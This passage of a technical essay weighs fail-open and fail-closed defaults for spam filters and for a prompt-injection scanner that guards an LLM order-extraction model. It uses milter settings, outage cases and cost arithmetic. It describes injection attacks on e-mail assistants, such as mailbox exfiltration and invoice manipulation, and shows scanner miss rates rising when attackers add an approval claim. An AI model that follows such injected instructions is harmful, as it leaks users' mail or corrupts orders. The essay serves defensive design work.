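- rescan the 250 automatically and review the other 6, for about $37

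Rescanning all 256 messages isn't a complete policy, because the 6 would keep failing. The $0.10 cost of an automatic retry applies only if the scanner returns a verdict once it is back, which it never does for these 6. So the two classes need different defaults even if no attacker ever writes to the wholesaler.

AWS's Route 53, a service that directs internet users to working servers, makes a similar distinction. It normally avoids servers that fail a health check, but if every server fails, it treats them all as healthy. This gives some protection against a badly configured check, which working servers can fail. A universal failure is poor evidence against any one server, just as a total scanner outage is poor evidence against any one e-mail. Route 53 fails open in this case, but the wholesaler doesn't have to, because its mail can wait for the scanner.

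*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a 2026 paper, gives another example, in which language models supervise a simulated chemical plant. If a request times out or the connection breaks, the software stops the control loop and logs a failure, without retrying. If the software can't parse a model's reply, it asks for a revision and supplies details of the error. A mail gate shouldn't copy this grouping exactly, because the grouping treats every timeout as a transport fault, and the sender of an e-mail may have caused the timeout.

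### Attackers who wait for an outage or cause one

If an attacker knows about a one-hour outage and sends a single injection during it, about 1 in 251 unscanned messages is an injection, rather than 1 in 10,000. Passing an unscanned message then costs about $20, ten times as much as human review. The probe doesn't help here, because it correctly reports an outage and the scanner fails on the injection for the same reason it fails on every other message.

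An attacker may also cause the outage. A message that crashes one worker can crash them all if the gate keeps passing it to other workers. When an injection then arrives in a separate e-mail, the probe fails and everything looks like an ordinary outage. AWS makes the general point that a bug that brings down one server can bring down the rest, since they all run the same software.

If the gate records which messages the workers were scanning when they stopped, any message that caused the outage is probably among them, and the wholesaler can scan those few in isolation before it releases the rest. This doesn't help against someone who waits for an outage before sending a message. Only the outage default can protect against that, and holding mail until the scanner returns is much safer than passing it.

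### Limits on size, time and share of the scanner

The designer can also make it harder for one message, or one sender, to stop the scanner.

The simplest measure is a size cap, like the length check in Romitelli's pipeline, which keeps an oversized message from reaching a worker. The gate then holds the message for a clear reason, its size, instead of a timeout that load might have caused.

A time limit frees the worker when a scan runs too long. According to its release notes, ClamAV introduced a default limit of two minutes to prevent denial of service through overly long scans. Microsoft's filter defaults to five minutes, and administrators can set the limit from 10 seconds to 15 minutes.

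The length of the time limit matters because a hanging request occupies a worker until the limit expires. In an example from Google, a service receives 1,000 requests a second and has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. Requests normally take a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests begin to hang and the limit is 100 seconds, those requests alone would need 5,000 threads (50 a second for 100 seconds), and about 80% of all requests fail. If the wholesaler has eight workers and a five-minute limit, eight hanging messages that arrive within five minutes will occupy all of them, whereas with a five-second limit they would have to arrive within five seconds.

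If the time limit is very short, the most demanding requests fail every time. The wholesaler should therefore set the time and size limits together, so that the scanner normally finishes the largest permitted message in time, even on a busy day. A timeout on a permitted message is then unusual, and better evidence that something is wrong with the message. The scanner also has to stop work when the time limit expires. Otherwise the worker stays busy with an answer that nobody will use, because the gate has already moved on.

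Quotas limit how much of the scanner one sender can use. Google suggests allowing any one client at most 25% of the threads, which would be two of the wholesaler's eight workers. Brooker (2026) describes a more flexible scheme, in which each customer has a small set of queues, each request joins the shortest queue in that set, and the sets change periodically. This isolates heavy users well as long as they are a small share of all customers. That may not hold for e-mail, because an attacker can write from many addresses. A quota tied to the sending domain or the connecting server is harder to evade than one tied to the "From" address, though an attacker with enough domains can still get around it.

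Dividing workers into groups limits the damage when a message gets through and crashes a worker. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives the arithmetic for eight workers. If they all share the work, one "poisonous request" can crash all eight, one after another. If they form four fixed pairs, it can stop only one pair, and a quarter of customers lose service. The article's preferred method, shuffle sharding, assigns each customer one of the 28 possible pairs. Only customers with the same pair as the sender lose both workers, about 1 in 28 if customers are spread evenly. Others may lose one worker and then depend on a retry reaching the other. Bray also says shuffle sharding is usually the smartest approach to poison pills.

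For the wholesaler, this works only if the gate never sends a failed message outside its sender's pair, except to the isolated worker used for the last attempt. Separate pairs also make the probe more useful, because if one pair goes down while probes to the others succeed, a network-wide fault is unlikely and the messages the failed pair was scanning are worth examining.

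## Choosing the default for a spam classifier

When the spam classifier is completely down, the mail server still has to reply to each server that offers it a message. It can accept the message unscanned, defer it, reject it, or accept and hold it. An administrator who never chooses gets the software's default, which varies by product.

### What the software does by default

Many spam classifiers run as milters. A milter (short for "mail filter"), as Stalwart's *Milter filters* explains, is an external program that a mail server consults while it receives a message. The milter answers with a decision, such as accept, reject or temporary failure. In Postfix, an open-source mail server, a setting called `milter_default_action` determines what happens when the milter fails. Postfix's own documentation lists four values:

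- `tempfail`, the default, defers the message.
- `accept` takes the mail as if the filter didn't exist.
- `reject` returns a permanent error.
- `quarantine`, available since version 2.6, accepts the message but freezes it in a queue called "hold".

Since version 3.0, an administrator can also give each filter its own action and time limits. The documentation's example is a "non-critical" filter that gets ten seconds to connect before Postfix carries on without it. A server with separate filters for spam and viruses could therefore pass mail when the first fails and defer it when the second does (the port numbers are invented):

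```
milter_default_action = tempfail
smtpd_milters =
    { inet:127.0.0.1:9001, connect_timeout=10s, default_action=accept }
    inet:127.0.0.1:9002
```

Exim, another open-source mail server, also defers by default. According to *Content scanning at ACL time*, a chapter of its manual, any error in running the spam classifier SpamAssassin defers the message unless the administrator adds `/defer_ok` to the rule. The virus check works the same way, with a time limit of two minutes. Exim can also use up to 32 SpamAssassin servers. If one doesn't respond, Exim tries all the others before deferring, so a spare server can keep many failures from delaying mail. Sendmail, an older mail server, has an `F=` option for passing, deferring or rejecting mail when the milter (mail filter) is unavailable, according to an exchange in *Bug Report* (Skoll, 2004).

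Danami's *Milter Settings* documents a filtering product for web-hosting control panels that ships with `milter_default_action` set to `accept`. Its filter runs on Amavis, which checks for viruses as well as spam, so this default lets both through when the filter fails. Danami doesn't explain the choice. A hosting company probably gets more calls about missing mail than about extra spam, which would fit MITRE's explanation that vendors fail open to save on support.

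### Why deferral normally loses no mail

Until the wholesaler's server accepts a message, the sending server still has it. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the standard known as RFC 5321, requires the sending server to queue mail it can't transmit immediately and retry periodically. Retries should generally be at least 30 minutes apart, and the server generally needs to keep trying for at least four or five days. If the classifier is down for an hour, the wholesaler should lose no orders from servers that follow these rules.

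However, the delay can be much longer than the outage. Klensin favours two connection attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours. Suppose the classifier fails at 9:00 and recovers at 10:00. A server that tries to deliver an order at 9:00 and 9:30 may not try again until 11:30 or even 12:30, whereas an order first sent at 9:45 gets through at 10:15. If mail arrives evenly, half the messages wait about half an hour and the other half about three hours, for an average of 1.75 hours. At $0.10 an hour, the wholesaler's cost of deferring a message rises from $0.06 to about $0.105, compared with $0.02 for passing it.

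Most customers wouldn't hear about a delay of that length. By default, Exchange notifies a sender of a delay only after four hours, according to Microsoft's *Message retry, resubmit, and expiration intervals in Exchange Server*.

Some senders don't retry at all. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the July 2025 draft of the standard's successor, describes programs that keep no queue for retries as not "fully-capable". If a customer's stock-control system e-mails its orders directly and has no queue, a temporary error loses the order. Other servers may give up early, since the standard requires the retry settings to be configurable. The wholesaler can look for both kinds of sender by searching its logs for messages that it deferred once or twice and never saw again.

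### The case for passing unscanned mail

In a 2005 thread called *spam defer* on Exim's mailing list, an administrator asked what to do with mail when his server couldn't reach SpamAssassin and whether to treat his virus scanner the same way. Freislich replied that he let mail through when the spam check failed but not when the virus check did. He didn't want an overworked spam server to delay mail, and thought the worst outcome was that "an extra spam or two makes it through". He called a possible virus "a totally different threat" but added that others might differ.

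This follows the same reasoning as the comparison of harms, treating a virus that gets through as much more harmful than spam that does. Freislich's mention of overwork adds another reason to pass mail unscanned. Deferral suits a classifier that has crashed and will come back, because the mail can wait for it. If the classifier can't keep up with the volume, however, every deferred message returns and competes with new mail, and the delays grow until some senders give up. Passing some of the mail unscanned reduces the classifier's load.

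Fear of losing real mail is no reason to pass unscanned mail instead of deferring it, because deferring doesn't lose genuine messages. McDowell, who worked at Queen's University Belfast, wrote in the same thread that his users were "paranoid about losing genuine messages". The university therefore rejected only mail with very high spam scores and tagged the rest so that each user's own filter could sort it. But when SpamAssassin was down, a significant amount of obvious spam went through untagged, and the users' filters had no score to act on. The university added a check on whether SpamAssassin was running. Passing unscanned mail can thus disable every later filter that depends on the score, and deferring it avoids this.

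### The case for deferring

A spam classifier also stops some dangerous mail, such as phishing messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or payments. These messages may contain no virus for Freislich's scanner to find, so his division between harmless spam and dangerous viruses leaves them out.

Even rare phishing losses can change the default. The wholesaler estimates that a delivered spam message costs it $0.05 on average. With the longer delays above, deferring becomes cheaper than passing once that average reaches about $0.26. One phishing loss of $10,000 in every 47,000 delivered spam messages would make up the difference. At 167 spam messages an hour, that is one loss in about 280 hours of outage. A company with ten hours of outage a year would see one every 28 years on average, so it will probably never be able to tell from its own records which default is cheaper.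 It has to judge how easily its staff could be deceived and what other protection they have.

Readers of a filtered inbox also get used to seeing few bad messages. When the filter fails open, the inbox doesn't show that anything is wrong, so they have no reason to be more careful than usual. Unscanned mail can even be labeled as scanned. A 2008 post to Exim's mailing list, *spam/malware scanning with defer_ok*, describes a virus rule with `/defer_ok` added so that scanner trouble wouldn't hold up mail. The rule would also put the header "X-Virus-Scan: YES" on messages that nothing had scanned. The post discusses testing the variable that holds the virus's name, but this would show only whether the scanner had found a virus, not whether it had been running.

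A gate that passes unscanned mail should therefore label it as unscanned, and the reader's mail program should display the label. This reduces misplaced trust, though some people will ignore the label.

### Rejecting mail or holding it silently

Rejection is by far the most expensive option at the wholesaler's prices, but the sender usually finds out that the message was rejected. If the wholesaler's server holds an order instead, the customer's server records a successful delivery and stops trying, so she has no reason to telephone.

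The standard requires a server to notify the sender if it accepts a message and then can't deliver it. Klensin concedes that servers may in practice drop mail without telling the sender, but calls this "extremely dangerous" and would reserve it for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. During a classifier outage, the server can't establish this about any message. Holding mail in a queue that nobody reads has the same effect as dropping it, even if the administrator never intended that.

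Quarantining a message can also mean deleting it. Taler's *pepsi-stage-milter* documents a component that connects milters to a mail system. The component sends quarantined messages to the destination the administrator has configured for them, and deletes them if there is none. (When the filter itself fails, the component returns a temporary failure by default, as Postfix does.) MIMEDefang, a filtering program, quarantines the suspect part of a message by removing it and adding a warning, so the recipient knows to ask for it. Its separate "drop" action removes the part without telling the recipient.

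A company that wants to reject mail should do so while the sending server is still connected, which leaves any failure notice to that server. If the company instead accepted everything and later sent failure notices for mail it decided not to deliver, many of those notices would go to strangers, because spammers often forge the sender's address. In a one-hour outage, the wholesaler could send up to 167 of them. The standard advises against returning hostile messages unless the notice is likely to reach someone who can use it.

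Holding makes more sense when deferral isn't available. In *can postfix queue message till milter comes back*, a question on Server Fault, an administrator wanted Postfix to keep mail until his filter returned, because his requirements ruled out temporary errors. The answer recommended the `quarantine` action and warned that mail Postfix simply accepts during an outage doesn't go to the filter later. Held mail may also go unscanned when it is released. Postfix's documentation discusses requeued mail in connection with a separate list of filters for mail that didn't arrive over SMTP. An administrator who relies on the hold queue should add the classifier to that list and confirm that it scans released mail.

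### The Exchange failure of 1 January 2022

Deferring and holding both depend on the filter working later. At the start of 2022, it didn't for many organizations that ran their own Exchange servers. Microsoft's support note *Email stuck in queue* dates the first stuck messages to 00:01 UTC on 1 January.

The fullest account is Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022). The malware engine crashed while checking the version of its signature file, the list of threats it looks for. That day's version number was 2201010001, which begins with the date (year, month, day), and the error log showed that the software couldn't convert it to "long", a type of whole number. Commercial Integrator, a trade publication, repeats the news site BleepingComputer's explanation that the software stored the number in a variable with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Version numbers from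 2021 all began with 21 and were small enough to fit, but 2201010001 was too large.

Waiting couldn't fix this, because the number wasn't going to get smaller. Someone had to run a script, or do the same steps by hand, on each affected server that downloaded malware updates, and it was New Year's Day. One person commented under Microsoft's post that staff had returned from vacation to find that no e-mail had arrived since 1 January. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a wrongful refusal quickly, but that depends on someone being at work. Microsoft kept the number under the limit by starting new versions with 211233, which represents the nonexistent date 33 December 2021.

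In the meantime, administrators could restore their mail by turning off the protection. Wesselius (2022), in *The FIP-FS Scan Process failed initialisation*, told readers to disable malware scanning on all their Exchange servers and restart the service that moves mail. Microsoft's post removed the same workaround once a repair was available, and reminded customers who had used it to turn scanning back on. Until they did, servers that had stopped all mail passed all of it without scanning for malware. An estimate of the harm per message leaves out this risk of failing closed. If a system that fails closed has no planned way to restore mail, people under pressure will find one, and it may be much less safe than a default chosen in advance.

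A different default might not have helped. According to a reply in the comments under Microsoft's post, the queues formed because the transport service, the part of Exchange that moves mail, kept crashing. If so, the service crashed before it could apply any policy. The behavior of Exchange 2013 servers supports this explanation, since they could receive the same bad version, but their transport service didn't crash and no mail built up. A gate can only follow its default if it keeps running when the screener crashes, which is a good reason to run the two as separate processes.

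Where the mail waits matters too. In this failure, it waited in the organizations' own queues. If their servers had returned temporary errors instead, the sending servers would have kept the messages and retried. The standard recommends that senders keep retrying for four or five days. Microsoft's repair instructions include a sample run from about 29 hours after the failure began, well within that period. An organization that was closed for a week could still have lost mail, but the senders would have received failure notices.

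A designer who chooses to defer mail should therefore set a time limit in advance. For example, the wholesaler might alert a named employee after an hour and, after four hours, let that person pass mail without the spam check. The injection scanner would keep its own default throughout.

### Failures that the setting does not cover

An administrator can set `milter_default_action` to `accept` and still see temporary errors during an outage. Viktor Dukhovni explained why to a Postfix user in November 2019 (quoted in Tom, 2019). Postfix treats a 4xx reply from the milter as an ordinary answer, and applies the default action only if the milter drops the connection, times out or otherwise breaks off communication. Tom added that OpenDKIM, a milter for mail signatures, has its own settings for several kinds of error, some of which default to a temporary failure. Skoll had made the same point about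 Sendmail, where the milter has no access to the `F=` setting the administrator chose.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In Danami's product, Postfix connects to a milter, which connects to Amavis. `milter_default_action` controls the first connection and the `-P` option controls the second, and Danami sets both to pass mail. If an administrator changes only the first to `tempfail`, the server will appear to fail closed but will still pass unchecked mail whenever Amavis crashes while the milter is still working. Exim has a similar problem. According to a message McDowell quotes, a deferral inside a "warn" rule, which only adds headers, doesn't defer the message, and Exim moves on to the next rule. This is probably how the untagged spam got through in Belfast.

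A missing hostname can make Postfix refuse all mail, even when it is set to accept mail without the milter. Christian, a user of Postfix 3.4.14, ran his milter in a container (an isolated package of software) and set its action to `accept`. When he stopped the container, its hostname disappeared from the internal name server. Postfix treated the failed lookup as a fatal error and refused SMTP connections. When he used a numeric address instead, Postfix accepted mail as he had intended. This is one user's report about one version, but using a numeric address is an easy precaution.

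Finally, the sending and receiving servers can record different outcomes for the same message. In *If spamd times out*, a user called tropfstein described three ways that an Exim server with `defer_ok` set failed to get a result from SpamAssassin. When SpamAssassin's address didn't answer, or a firewall blocked it, Exim accepted the mail as expected. When the connection opened but reading the result timed out, Exim's log showed the message as completed, but the sending server recorded "417 Temporary delivery error". The sending server's log also recorded the end of the connection, so Exim's reply may never have reached it. The user couldn't reproduce the error, and the thread doesn't establish a cause.

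At the wholesaler, such a disagreement could mean a customer who ordered forty seals is sent eighty, because her server would send the message again. Postfix's documentation also warns that if time limits are too long, the sending server may hang up and deliver the message more than once. Danami lists the wait for the final reply as ten minutes for Postfix, twenty for qmail and an hour for Sendmail. The whole scan, including any retries, should finish well within the shortest of these. A resent message normally keeps the same identifier, so the wholesaler can also check each message's identifier against those of recent orders before extraction.

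Dukhovni thought administrators would do better to keep the milter working than to perfect how it fails. For a small company with a single spam classifier, adding a second copy probably helps more than carefully choosing a default. The default still matters, though, because copies share the same bugs, as the Exchange servers did.

### Defaults by type of mailbox

Different mailboxes in one company may need different defaults, but this isn't easy to configure on a mail server. Postfix lets an administrator vary the action by filter and, since version 3.2, by the address of the sending server. The wholesaler could use this to pass unscanned mail from its largest customers' servers while deferring everyone else's. Varying the action by recipient is harder, because one message can have several recipients, and the server normally gives one reply for all of them after receiving the text. Exim's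 manual suggests deferring every recipient after the first, so that the sending server delivers each copy separately. Giving the automated mailbox its own domain and mail server is simpler.

The orders inbox needs a stricter default than a person's inbox, even though passing was the better choice in the basic calculation. With the longer delays, deferring becomes the better choice once a clerk needs about half a minute to clean up the average spam message, and junk orders in the database probably take longer than that. Passing spam would also add to the injection scanner's load when the pipeline has already lost one screener.

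The table applies to an ordinary outage of a few hours at a company with a separate virus scanner that defers mail when the scanner fails. The entry for regulated mailboxes, where a rule requires the company to screen or keep mail, is a judgement that the company should check against its own rules.

| Mailbox | Default when the spam classifier is down | Main reason | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
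| Personal | Accept, with an "unscanned" label | The reader can recognize and delete most stray spam | Defer if the same filter also scans for viruses |
| Sales | Accept, with an "unscanned" label | A late or missing enquiry may cost a sale | Defer if staff handle payments or passwords from this inbox |
| Regulated | Defer | The company may have to show that it screened what it delivered | Hold, with a named person to release mail, if important senders can't retry |
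| Automated intake | Defer | Nobody reads the mail before it changes the database | After a set limit, let a person pass mail if the injection scanner is working and can carry the full load |

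## Choosing the default for an injection scanner before extraction

Because the injection scanner runs after the mail server has accepted a message, deferral isn't available during an outage. The gate can pass the message to the extraction model unscanned, hold it until the scanner is back, or send it to a person. The choice depends mostly on how much damage the model's output can do and how many injections a working scanner would have caught. (Messages that make the scanner fail need a person under any default.)

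### What an injection can do at extraction

An extraction model is least dangerous when it only fills in fields, because an injection can make the record false but can't make the model take actions. Résumé screening is a similar case. *ResumeShield* (2026) tested a screening pipeline on 104 documents, 72 of which carried injections hidden in nine different ways, and every injection succeeded when there was no defence. If a person checks the fields before anyone uses them, the loss is mainly the work of correcting the record, although Romitelli's recruiting database shows that a well-formed record attracts little suspicion.

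The stakes are higher when the extracted fields trigger an action. At the wholesaler, a false delivery address sends goods to the wrong place. In an accounts department, the fields might trigger a payment. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. One was an invoice meant to change a vendor's payment details through an AI-written summary. Such an attack can work even if the model cannot make payments, because a clerk or another program acts on what it writes.

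A model that can read other mail and send information out can do the most harm. The security company PromptArmor found that a single untrusted e-mail could make Superhuman AI, an e-mail assistant, leak a user's mail. When the user asked only for a summary of recent messages, the assistant sent an attacker content from dozens of other e-mails, including financial, legal and medical information. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 12 January 2026) says that Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix. Because researchers found and reported this vulnerability, it shows how much could be lost but is no evidence of how often such losses happen.

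The same injected e-mail could therefore waste a few minutes of a clerk's time or expose a whole mailbox, depending on what the company lets the model do. An order extractor doesn't need to read other mail. But a company that connects a general-purpose assistant to its orders inbox risks exposing the whole mailbox, perhaps without having thought of the assistant as an extractor.

### Holding mail from the model but not from people

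The main argument for failing closed is that some of these losses are permanent. A clerk can correct a row in the database, but can't recall a parcel that has reached a false address or an e-mail that an attacker has read. No one can step in beforehand either, because the model the attacker is trying to manipulate reads the input before any person does.

Holding a message also need not stop people from acting on it, because the gate can withhold it from the model while leaving it in the mailbox. If a customer with a leaking pump telephones, a clerk can open her e-mail and type the order in. Suppose one order in 500 is so urgent that an hour's wait costs the customer $300. That adds $0.60 to the average cost of holding a message, enough to make passing the cheaper choice if customers' losses count. But only about one such order arrives in a two-hour outage, and a clerk can enter it by hand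 for a couple of dollars.

This works only if the clerk learns which orders are urgent, so somebody has to answer the telephone or search the held mail for words like "today". The hold must also cover every model that can read the mailbox. If the clerk has an assistant that summarizes the inbox, as Superhuman's did, the held message may still reach a language model, one that can do more than the extractor. A message withheld from the model can also still deceive the clerk. The phishing e-mails in Mascellino's report targeted human readers as well.

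### How much a working scanner would have caught

The first argument for failing open is that an outage removes only the protection the scanner was providing, which is often modest in published tests.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents and attacks on them. The classifier missed 46% of the injections and wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate tasks. It did much better on a set of 60 actions that Ray compiled, flagging 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match the ways an agent can break its rules.

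The AgentDojo result is only a rough guide to how a mail scanner would perform. Meta built the classifier to judge content, but Ray tested it on 35 injection goals and 97 user tasks written as short instructions, without the surrounding e-mails or documents. With only 35 injections, sampling error alone means the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

Classifiers built specifically for prompt injection don't always do better. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 on injections embedded in other text. The larger one missed 13 of 60 harmful instructions and 104 of 150 instructions meant to hijack a language model's task, and it flagged 14.5% of harmless text. The smaller one flagged only 2.7% of harmless text but missed 54 of the harmful instructions and 145 of the hijacking instructions. For an order inbox, the miss rates for hijacking instructions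 are probably the relevant ones, because an instruction to enter a price of zero contains nothing that looks harmful.

The choice of test can also reverse the result. *Passing the Test You Trained On* set its detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless text that an agent's tools return, and almost every injection got through. On an older benchmark that includes e-mails, one of the same detectors, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection at the same false-alarm rate. A mail pipeline looks more like the older benchmark, but that result can't be relied on because, as the paper points out, nobody checks whether such benchmarks overlap with the detectors' training data.

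Lowering the threshold catches more injections, but it can also cause too many false alarms for the scanner to be usable. Ray set the threshold for Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose language model, to miss no more than about 10% of the AgentDojo injections. In testing, the model missed only 1% of them but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

Order mail may be especially hard to sort. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a sample of its detector's errors. In 44% of them, the detector missed an attack that crossed from one conversation into another, often disguised as a routine meeting confirmation. Its false alarms on a separate test of harmless text came mostly from technical instructions, discussions of security and ambiguous trigger words. Customers often write instructions such as "Ignore my earlier order and send forty," and an attacker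 could write almost the same sentence.

Attackers can also write injections to evade the scanner. Ray added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval to all 35 injections. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. This makes failing open look less harmful, since a scanner that would miss an attack doesn't protect against it even when running. It also means that the company needs some other protection even when the scanner is working.

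### The added harm of a two-hour outage

The earlier comparison assumed that a working scanner catches every injection. A real scanner misses some, so failing open during an outage adds only the harm from injections the scanner would have caught. If c is the share of injections it catches, the added harm per message is p·c·H, where p is still the base rate and H is the harm from an injection that gets through.

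In two hours, 500 messages arrive at the wholesaler's injection gate. At 1 injection in 10,000 messages, they include 0.05 injections on average. If the scanner is as good as Llama-Guard-3-8B was on AgentDojo, it would have caught 54% of those, or 0.027. At $5,000 each, passing the mail adds

0.05 × 0.54 × $5,000 = $135

of expected harm. Holding the messages and rescanning them costs $50, at $0.10 each. (The $0.10 is the price of an hour's delay, and a message that arrives during a two-hour outage waits an hour on average.) Having a person review all 500 costs $1,000. Even a reviewer who caught every injection would prevent only $250 of harm, so manual review loses to both of the other options.

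The weakness of scanners therefore reduces the case for failing closed without destroying it. On this simple comparison, holding is cheaper as long as the scanner catches more than 20% of injections. Applying the published miss rates to the wholesaler gives:

| Scanner and test | Injections missed | Added harm from passing 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger model, harmful instructions | 22% | $196 |
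| Llama-Guard-3-8B, AgentDojo | 46% | $135 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger model, hijacking instructions | 69% | $77 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller model, harmful instructions | 90% | $25 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller model, hijacking instructions | 97% | $8 |

At a cost of $50, only the first three scanners are worth waiting for. A company with a scanner as weak as the last two can reasonably fail open, but it should also consider whether the scanner is worth running.

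These figures leave out false alarms. If the gate passes the 500 messages, none of them causes a false alarm. If it rescans them and the scanner flags 10% of harmless mail, a person has to look at 50 messages, which costs $100. Holding then costs $150, slightly more than the $135 it saves. In general, with f as the share of harmless mail that the scanner flags, D the price of the delay and R the price of a review, holding is cheaper when

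p·c·H > D + f·R

With the wholesaler's prices, c must be more than 0.2 + 4f. A scanner that flags 1% of harmless mail is worth waiting for only if it catches more than 24% of injections, and one that flags 10% must catch more than 60%.

The wholesaler would notice a scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate long before any outage. Each day the scanner would flag about 600 orders, which would cost $1,200 to review, and prevent an average of $1,620 in harm. A company in that position would probably raise the threshold, which would lower both f and c. It needs to measure both rates on its own mail, because the 97 task descriptions and 35 injection goals in Ray's test don't look much like orders for pump seals.

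The false alarms matter here only because the two totals were close to begin with. In a setting where an injection does much more or much less damage, the better choice is clear (the three prices are invented):

| What the model's output can do | Cost of a successful injection | Added harm from passing 500 messages | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill fields that a person checks before use | $200 | $5 | Pass |
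| Trigger a shipment | $5,000 | $135 | Hold, if false alarms are below 8.5% |
| Read other mail and send | $200,000 | $5,400 | Hold |

If the model can read other mail and send messages, even reviewing all 500 messages by hand is cheaper than passing them. For the wholesaler, holding is the better default, but not by a large margin.

Attackers who know about an outage can also change which default is better. The calculation puts the chance of an injection arriving during the two hours at 5%, and a rise to 5.6% is enough to make holding the better choice, even with the 10% false-alarm rate. If an attacker is certain to send an injection during the outage, the added harm is $2,700. A scanner should therefore have a stricter default than the average rate suggests if outsiders can tell when it fails, for instance because the company's order confirmations stop.

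The remaining objection is that holding mail stops the business. This objection is weak for a two-hour hold but stronger for a two-day one. The cost of a delay probably rises faster than its length, because customers who have waited a day start to order elsewhere. If a two-day hold costs $10 a message in lost orders, that is about 37 times the $0.27 of added harm it prevents. The company therefore needs something between holding everything and passing everything.

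### What existing products do

Several companies and projects document what their products do when a check is unavailable. *Guard* describes the cos Guard service, which screens mail for an AI agent that sorts a user's inbox. The mailbox provider mails.ai explains its scanner in *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, describes checks on what an agent may send rather than an injection scanner. Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, which inspects the prompts and tool use of AI agents such as coding assistants. Wazuh's *Detection classes* covers Lumen, which inspects people's exchanges with AI tools on their own computers.

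| Product | What happens when the check is unavailable | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Guard*, verdict | The agent gets the answer "unavailable" and must treat the message as untrusted | Failing open would give the agent a false all-clear on text that an attacker controls |
| *Guard*, mail sorting | The agent processes the message unscanned and tells the user | A dropped message would leave no record to release, and losing real mail is worse than a short gap |
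| mails.ai | The customer's program gets the message with a score of 0.5 and the mark "scan_unavailable" | Silently swallowing mail is worse than labelling it and letting the customer decide |
| Nylas | The agent can't perform the action | Injected text can override a prompt but not code, and nobody can recall a sent message |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | The agent carries on, with a warning | Disabling a developer's tool because of a restart is worse than a brief gap in inspection |
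| Wazuh Lumen | The exchange goes through unchanged | Lumen should never cause an outage in the user's AI tool |

The reason given for Nylas is its general argument for putting such checks in code, since it recommends failing closed without a separate explanation.

The two products that fail open throughout, DefenseClaw and Lumen, stand between a person and a tool they are using, so blocking immediately stops their work. Nobody waits for the wholesaler's extraction model, so this reason for failing open carries little weight in a mail pipeline. Cisco itself advises the strictest settings for regulated services that several customers share, where no inspection may be missed, and recommends alerting someone as soon as the inspection service goes down. Wazuh plans a fail-closed option for high-security customers but hasn't built one.

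Guard uses different defaults for two parts of the same system. When the component that ranks search results is down, search falls back to keyword matching, because the worst outcome is a poorer list of results. When the injection classifier is down, the verdict is "untrusted". The wholesaler's two gates differ because of the same comparison of harms.

But Guard's mail sorting overrides the strict verdict and processes the mail anyway, partly because the component that runs the classifier also keeps the quarantine records. When that component fails, nothing can record that a message is waiting. The makers compare processing the mail with dropping it, and prefer processing. A separate hold queue would have given them a third option. The wholesaler should therefore store held mail somewhere that keeps working when the scanner fails. In Guard's case, it might be enough to leave the message unmarked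 so that the next pass through the inbox picks it up again.

Guard is also off by default, so users have no scanning unless they turn it on. Its default classifier is the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model, with a threshold of 0.5. *Confidently Wrong* used a threshold of 0.004, so Guard's setting would flag no more of the same texts and miss at least as many injections. The documentation calls 0.5 safe based on four examples, one harmless e-mail and three injections, which the model separated almost perfectly.

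mails.ai delivers unscanned mail with a score of 0.5, so the customer's threshold determines whether it passes. The service's sample code sends any message with a score of 0.5 or more to a person, so a customer who copies the code fails closed. If the customer later raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, unscanned mail will also pass, and the customer will have unintentionally switched to failing open.

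### Extracting with fewer powers

The simplest way to make an outage less dangerous is to give the model no tools. The extraction model receives one message and returns fields. It cannot itself open other mail, send anything or write to the database. Some makers of mail software take this approach in part. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), on a connector that lets an AI assistant use a mailbox, describes removing some tools instead of guarding them, and refusing recipients according to where their addresses appeared. Nylas recommends letting an agent write drafts but not send them. It is better to remove unneeded tools permanently than only during outages, because that would add a switch that can itself fail.

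A second control is to mark the e-mail's text as data so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. In the *ResumeShield* test, this alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero, while three filters without the marking still let 17% through. Those figures imply that losing the filters in an outage would let no more attacks succeed as long as the text was still marked. But the test used a small set of documents and nine fixed techniques, and results from other models are much less encouraging.

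*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested defences inside the prompt and limits outside it, using two open language models of different sizes on 13 tasks with injected instructions. The strictest limits are task-bound, meaning that ordinary code allows only the actions and values that the user's request calls for. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, out of 156 for each combination of model and defence.

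| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt, text marked as data | 42% | 40% |
| Text marked as data, with a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Task-bound limits | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound limits, text marked as data, with a detector | 0% | 0% |

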